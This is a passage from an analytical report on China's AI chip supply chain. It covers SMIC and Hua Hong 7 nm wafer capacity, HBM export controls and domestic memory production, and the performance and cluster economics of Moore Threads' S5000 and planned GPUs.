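SMIC does not publish its 7 nm capacity, and outside estimates differ by a factor of about three. Patel and colleagues gave the highest estimate and called it conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relayed the lowest, which the Japanese newspaper Nikkei got from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, cited an estimate from the bank UBS that also covers older processes. The figure for Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, comes from heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

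| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, cited by Tom's Hardware | All of China, 28/22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 |
| heise online | Hua Hong, 7 nm | Several thousand by end of 2026 |

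Some of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues estimated capacity, while Nikkei's figure is for output, which would be lower if SMIC were still bringing new machines into use. Tom's Hardware infers from the UBS figure that SMIC's 7 nm lines produce considerably fewer than 30,000 wafers a month, which is closer to Nikkei's number.

SMIC's company-wide figures give a rough check on the forecasts. Its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 1.1 million 200 mm wafers a month, according to AnySilicon, or roughly 490,000 of the 300 mm wafers that advanced chips use. It added about 8,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity that quarter, which would come to 32,000 in a year across all its processes. Patel and colleagues forecast a rise at advanced nodes of 15,000 in 2026 and 20,000 in 2027, which is possible if those nodes get about half of the new capacity in the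 first year and nearly two-thirds in the second. Nikkei's target looks much harder to reach because it requires at least 80,000 more wafers a month within two years, and SMIC would add only 64,000 across all its processes at its recent pace. Hua Hong and Huawei's own factories would have to supply much of the rest.

### Who gets the wafers

TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) cited a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it towards Huawei. investingLive's *Huawei gains state backing as chip shortages worsen under U.S. curbs* (2025) reported that AI start-ups were delaying projects as competition for capacity grew.

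The number of competitors has made this worse. By July 2026, fifteen chipmakers were pursuing SMIC's 7 nm capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, MetaX and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu among the users of N+2. Cambricon is probably the strongest rival after Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported that it was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and that the internet company ByteDance placed more than half of its orders. JP Morgan's analysts expected Cambricon to get only 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC that year, so even a designer with a customer like ByteDance may fall well short of its target.

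No known published estimate gives Moore Threads' share, but its accounts provide a rough upper limit. The goods it sold in the year to mid-2026 cost it about 1.05 billion yuan. If all of that had been spent on 7 nm wafers at an assumed price of 70,000 yuan (about $10,000) each, it would have bought about 15,000 wafers, or 1,250 a month. That is around 2% of the higher estimate for SMIC's 2026 capacity and 6% of Nikkei's figure for all of China. The true number must be lower because the same sum also paid for memory, servers and packaging, although the company may also have ordered wafers it has not yet received.

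Moore Threads is such a small customer that it could grow quickly without taking much capacity from SMIC's other customers, but it also has little bargaining power when SMIC is nearly full. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Both facts apply to the whole company, so they are weaker evidence about its 7 nm lines. Still, higher wafer prices would be consistent with the fall in Moore Threads' gross margin in the first half of 2026.

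Hua Hong is the most promising alternative. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to it on the government's orders. If Hua Hong's version stays close to the original, a designer could move an N+2 chip there with much less rework than changing foundries normally requires. However, a few thousand wafers a month, split among fifteen designers, would leave little for each.

Huawei's own factories could help Moore Threads indirectly by freeing capacity at SMIC. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's by 2026. That now looks too optimistic, because two Huawei-linked companies are still building pilot lines and development capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the Nikkei report. Huawei's shift to N+3 for its Ascend 950PR may also free some N+2 capacity, but probably not much if the two processes share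 machines, because N+3 wafers need more steps.

### Whether logic capacity is the bottleneck

Liang and Li argue that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity holds back Chinese AI chips more immediately than any weakness in design. Epoch AI and Patel et al. instead see the shortage of high-bandwidth memory as the main constraint, at least for Huawei. Patel et al. point out that Beijing asked for looser controls on that memory in trade talks, not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

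How much advanced capacity SMIC has left for designers other than Huawei depends heavily on which capacity estimate is right. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Huawei AI chips in 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two 400 mm² dies. At a 20% yield, the Ascend 950s would need about 6,000 wafers a month. Every ten million Kirin phone chips a year would take roughly another 3,000 wafers a month, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Most of SMIC's advanced wafers would be left for other designers if it can make 60,000 a month, but Huawei could take nearly all of them if SMIC makes fewer than 20,000.

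The reports of rationing fit the lower figure better, though low yields at other designers could also cause a shortage even if the higher figure is correct. Both sides may be right about different companies. Huawei gets priority for wafers, so it is more likely to run out of memory than wafers. Moore Threads has no known priority at SMIC and could be short of wafers even when China has enough overall, particularly for any product that uses ordinary graphics memory.

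## Memory, packaging and the performance of the finished chips

Moore Threads' graphics cards and its older AI cards use ordinary graphics memory. Its current AI card, the MTT S5000, very probably uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which foreign makers have needed a US licence to sell to any Chinese buyer since the end of 2024. The company therefore has to find two scarce inputs, HBM and advanced wafers.

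### Why AI chips need HBM

A processor can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies data. Memory bandwidth depends on the number of data wires and the speed of each one. Graphics memory (GDDR) chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, and each has 32 data wires. At 16 gigabits per second per wire, one GDDR6 chip supplies 64 GB/s. A circuit board has little room for more wires, so HBM makers build upwards instead:

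1. The memory maker etches tiny vertical holes through each memory die and fills them with metal. These connections are known as through-silicon vias.
2. It thins the dies and bonds eight or more of them in a stack, on top of a base die that manages the connection to the processor.
3. A packaging firm places the stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board.

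Each HBM stack has 1,024 data wires. In HBM2E, a generation from around 2020, each wire carries about 3.6 gigabits per second, so one stack supplies about 460 GB/s, as much as seven GDDR6 chips.

The newest generation, HBM4, may be harder for China to copy. 钛媒体's *HBM正在被重新定义* (August 2026) describes a shift to base dies made on logic processes, which foundries use for processors. If Chinese memory makers make the same shift, their base dies could compete with GPUs for foundry capacity.

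### The December 2024 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its HBM control on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Any stack with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence to be shipped to China, including stacks made in South Korea with American technology. HBM2E is well over this limit, with 460 GB/s from about 110 mm², or 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre, although Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E.

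A narrow exemption covers HBM stacks with bandwidth below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, mainly so that non-Chinese designers can have chips packaged in China. Moore Threads is on the Entity List, so it could not use the exemption. The HBM control doesn't cover GDDR, although the Entity List restrictions can still apply to it. The control also doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor, which falls under the rules for the processor. Chinese companies may therefore be able to buy foreign HBM as part of an Nvidia H200, but not as loose stacks for a Chinese GPU.

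The control appears to be in force in late 2026, since there is no known repeal.

### Stockpiles and Chinese production

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that China had obtained 13 million memory stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Chinese buyers had a month between the announcement of the US restrictions and the compliance date, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that time. Some stacks arrived later through a loophole, attached to non-functional chips from which buyers could remove them. The total was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025.

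China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is the main domestic alternative. In 2025 it could make a little over 250,000 memory wafers a month, but it had shipped little HBM and had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought it could still buy leading equipment from Japanese suppliers for making through-silicon vias, and could use older bonding machines at little extra cost.

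The forecast of 2 million memory stacks from CXMT is over a year old and may be too low. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Huawei AI chips in 2026, which would need far more memory than that. The rest would have to come from higher CXMT output, older stockpiles that lasted longer than expected, or another source. Huawei has announced HBM of its own design but has not said who manufactures it.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. 半导体行业观察's *天下苦DRAM久矣* reports that one HBM wafer uses about as much capacity as three wafers of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs. Prices for ordinary memory are at record highs, so CXMT gives up a lot of revenue when it converts a line to HBM, though government pressure may matter more than profit.

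Foreign HBM supply would be tight even without the US control. STAR Market Daily's *存储又涨价？真正原因找到了！* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all of its 2027 HBM output and that SK Hynix has sold nearly all its memory capacity through 2029. In August 2026, HBM cost about five times as much on the spot market as under long-term contracts, according to 东方财富网's *HBM现货价格飙至长协五倍* (2026). A company that cannot sign a contract with Samsung or SK Hynix probably pays closer to the spot price, if it can buy foreign stacks at all.

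### Packaging in China

Packaging is probably less of an obstacle than memory. In its 2025 draft prospectus, Moore Threads wrote that all of its packaging and testing was now domestic. It also said it had reached volume production with 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer, and that the interposers were Chinese. An interposer contains wiring but no advanced transistors, so a factory can make one with equipment several generations old. Moore Threads did not name the packaging firm in the draft.

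JCET and Tongfu, two of China's largest packaging companies, are also building capacity to stack HBM from CXMT's wafers, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung and SK Hynix do this work themselves. Splitting the work lets several Chinese firms develop the process at once. It also means sanctions on CXMT alone would miss part of the supply chain.

Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a failed package can waste a good GPU die and all of its memory. If each of five stacks had a 98% chance of attaching correctly, about 10% of packages would fail. Chinese firms' actual failure rates are not public.

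Some Chinese companies hope to avoid HBM altogether. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes work by the company DFSX on new ways to combine several dies with three-dimensional memory. There is no evidence that Moore Threads uses this technology.

### Which memory each card uses

The S80's specifications come from Moore Threads' *MTT S80* product page, and the S4000's memory capacity and bandwidth come from the company's *MTT S4000* page. Tom's Hardware identified the S4000's memory as GDDR6 and listed the older server cards.

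| Card | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S80 | GDDR6 | 16 GB | 448 GB/s |
| MTT S2000 | Not stated | 32 GB | Not stated |
| MTT S3000 | Probably GDDR6 | 32 GB | 448 GB/s |
| MTT S4000 | GDDR6 | 48 GB | 768 GB/s |
| MTT S5000 | Probably HBM | 80 GB | 1,600 GB/s |

快科技's *摩尔线程：20000卡全功能GPU产品已完成交付并集群点亮* (2026), a report on a large delivery of S5000 cards, lists a computing speed of up to 1,000 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) and a link speed between cards of 784 GB/s. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S5000*, doesn't specify the memory type or supplier.

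The memory's capacity and bandwidth strongly suggest that it is HBM. Five 16 GB stacks would give exactly 80 GB, and each would need to supply only 320 GB/s, well below HBM2E's maximum. Matching both figures with GDDR6 would take around 40 of the largest common chips, which would be very hard to fit around one processor. The draft prospectus also described an HBM controller, designed in-house, that works with both foreign and Chinese stacks.

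The memory supplier is harder to identify. Moore Threads finished the S5000's chip in 2024, before CXMT was shipping much HBM, so the first cards probably used foreign stacks. Later cards could use foreign stacks or CXMT's. If each card has five stacks, a 20,000-card cluster needs 100,000, about 5% of the stacks that Patel and colleagues forecast CXMT will make in 2026. Moore Threads could get that many, but it has to compete for them with Huawei and other larger buyers.

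The S5000's headline speed of 1,000 TFLOPS is probably its speed with 8-bit numbers, the least precise format it supports. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), a white paper on running AI models, converts a server's estimated monthly revenue into revenue per unit of computing power. The conversion implies 4,000 TFLOPS for eight cards, or 500 each, which is probably the 16-bit speed. Nvidia's H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so the S5000 has about half the H100's computing speed rather than matching it.

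### How bandwidth limits text generation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each one, the processor normally has to read all the parameters that the model uses. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To run a model with 32 billion parameters stored at one byte each, a card must read 32 GB per token. The table applies this to several cards. The Nvidia and Huawei figures are the makers' published specifications, and the Ascend 950 figures come from plans Huawei announced in September 2025.

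| Card | Capacity | Bandwidth | 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S4000 | 48 GB | 768 GB/s | Not applicable | 24 |
| MTT S5000 | 80 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 1,000 | 50 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 1,000 | 50 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned for late 2026) | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 1,000 | 125 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 1,979 | 105 |
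| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 1,979 | 150 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 22,000 GB/s | About 17,500 | 688 |

On paper, the S5000 matches Huawei's Ascend 950PR in bandwidth and 8-bit speed, although the Huawei chip has more memory and supports faster 4-bit calculation. Both are far behind Nvidia's chips. Rubin has nearly fourteen times the S5000's bandwidth, and even the H200, which Washington may now license for sale to China, has three times the S5000's.

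Serving many users at once softens the limit because the processor can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. But each user also has a KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far, and the processor must read each one separately. For B users, a model of W gigabytes and a cache of K gigabytes each, the ceiling becomes:

total tokens per second ≤ B × bandwidth ÷ (W + B × K)

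If each user's cache takes 1 GB, or about 8,000 tokens of text for a typical model of this size, the S5000 can serve 48 users with the 48 GB left after loading the model. Together they get at most 960 tokens per second, nineteen times the single-user ceiling, but each gets only 20. An H100 serving the same 48 users could reach about 2,010 tokens per second. Batching raises the output of both cards, but the H100 is still about twice as fast.

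Moore Threads' results show a similar trade-off. With the Chinese AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow, it ran DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 48 S5000s and reported more than 1,000 generated tokens per second per card. The average wait for each token could be as long as 100 milliseconds, so an individual user might get only 10 tokens per second. The test also used a technique that predicts several tokens in one pass, which can push generation speed above the simple ceiling.

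The white paper proposes a different way around the problem, which is to split the work between two types of GPU. Reading a user's prompt takes a lot of calculation but relatively little bandwidth, so S5000s would handle that stage and send the results to a GPU with more bandwidth, which would write the answer. The paper does not name the second GPU, but a diagram shows it running CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so it is probably an Nvidia chip. The proposal is sensible engineering, but it also suggests that Moore Threads sees bandwidth as the S5000's weak point.

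The white paper's tests used S5000s for both stages, so the mixed design still has no published result. One eight-card server processed 95,920 prompt tokens per second, but 90% of those were already in the cache, so it computed only about 9,600 new ones per second.

### What Huashan and Lushan would need

Huashan, the next large AI chip, is meant to close much of the gap. Founder Zhang Jianzhong has said it beats Nvidia's H100 and H200 in computing power, bandwidth and memory capacity, according to TrendForce, but Moore Threads has not released full specifications. The chip appears to have two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, according to the technology site Wccftech, which TrendForce cites.

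If that is right, Huashan needs better memory than the S5000. To beat the H200's 4,800 GB/s with eight stacks, Huashan would need more than 600 GB/s from each, which takes HBM3 or something newer. Eight 16 GB stacks would also hold only 128 GB, less than the H200's 141 GB. Moore Threads would need a Chinese maker to produce HBM3 in volume, or a stockpile of foreign stacks. Each card would also use eight stacks instead of five, so the same number of stacks would make fewer cards.

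Lushan, the next graphics chip, avoids the HBM problem. Downing (2026), in *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB*, reports that Moore Threads has teased four times the S80's 16 GB of memory. TechSpot (2026), in *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM*, says the memory could be GDDR6 and expects the chip to launch at the company's conference on 29–30 December. Moore Threads claims up to 15 times the S80's gaming performance, but nobody outside the company has tested this.

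The cost of memory could still be a problem. A common 8-gigabit memory chip sold for $27.50 under contract in October 2026, according to STAR Market Daily, which would put 64 GB at about $1,760. GDDR6 is priced separately, but a 64 GB card is unlikely to be cheap, and Moore Threads may sell most Lushan cards with less memory.

### Whether clusters make up for weaker chips

Moore Threads' answer to the performance gap is to connect many cards. In December 2025, Moore Threads published four figures for a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs:

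- **60% utilisation on dense models.** A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. During training, the cards did 60% of the useful calculations that they could do in theory.
- **40% utilisation on mixture-of-experts models.** These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token.
- **95% scaling efficiency.** If a cluster grows tenfold, it does about 9.5 times the work.
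- **More than 90% effective training time.** Failures and restarts took up less than a tenth of the schedule.

The 60% utilisation for dense models is high compared with the roughly 40% Meta reached when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. But utilisation is a share of each chip's own maximum. At 16-bit precision, 60% of the S5000's 500 TFLOPS is 300, while 40% of the H100's 989 is 396, so the S5000 is about 76% as fast. Moore Threads gives a similar figure on its product page, "over 74%" of a leading foreign chip. High utilisation is also easier for the S5000 to reach because its links between cards are nearly as fast as the H100's 900 GB/s, while its processor has about half the peak speed.

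The mixture-of-experts figure matters more, since many leading models, including DeepSeek's, now use this design. The experts are on different cards, so every card must constantly exchange data with many others. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found much lower GPU utilization for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one on 1,024 GPUs, mainly because each server had a single network connection. Even on Nvidia's equipment, links between servers are slower than links within them. In the H100 cluster used for *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025), each GPU could send 450 GB/s within its server but only 50 GB/s to other servers.

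If the figures are accurate, the 10,240-card cluster could train a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about 26 days, at 60% utilisation and 90% effective time. A run of 10²⁶ operations, closer to the scale of the largest models, would take about 14 months, or about seven months on a 20,000-card cluster with the same efficiency. For mixture-of-experts models, the same number of operations would take 50% longer.

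快科技 reported on 6 December 2026 that a customer had installed and switched on a cluster of 20,000 Moore Threads S5000s, mainly for training large models. This is good evidence that the company can obtain enough chips and memory for tens of thousands of GPUs, but there are no training results yet.

No known independent test confirms the figures for the 10,000-GPU cluster. The best outside evidence comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which trained its robotics model RoboBrain 2.5 on about 1,000 S5000s, although it worked with Moore Threads to do so. For the larger cluster, Moore Threads reports that the training error of a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stayed within 0.6% of a run on foreign chips over the first 30,000 steps. That suggests the cards calculate correctly, but it gives little information about speed or cost.

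Partners who spoke to the Chinese news site Jiemian made more modest claims. In Xu's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance*, one says that Chinese GPUs trail the leading products by one or two generations but are already cost-effective for many tasks that involve running models.

Clustering uses a lot of power. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72. Huawei's system delivered almost twice the computing power but drew 4.1 times the electricity, or 2.5 times as much for each calculation. Moore Threads does not give the S5000's power consumption on its product page, so the same comparison isn't possible, but a chip made on an older process is likely to have a similar disadvantage. China can build power stations more easily than it can buy EUV machines, so the government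 and large customers may accept the higher power use.

The added hardware also affects Moore Threads' profits. Tencent Finance's *寒王、摩王“期中考试”不及格？* (2026) reports that the company's gross margin fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the second, when it delivered its 660-million-yuan cluster order. The timing suggests that bought-in cluster equipment explains more of the decline than the half-year results alone indicate, though rising material costs also contributed.

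Clustering also uses more of the parts that are hardest to get, which is the larger difficulty. At the utilisation rates above, matching 10,000 H100s takes about 13,000 S5000s. If each S5000 has five HBM stacks, the cluster needs 65,000 stacks, compared with 50,000 for the H100s. It also needs a larger number of advanced wafers, from foundries with lower yields. The ratio is much worse against Nvidia's newer chips. A B200, from the generation before Rubin, has a 16-bit speed of about 2,250 TFLOPS, so at 40% utilisation it does the work of three S5000s.
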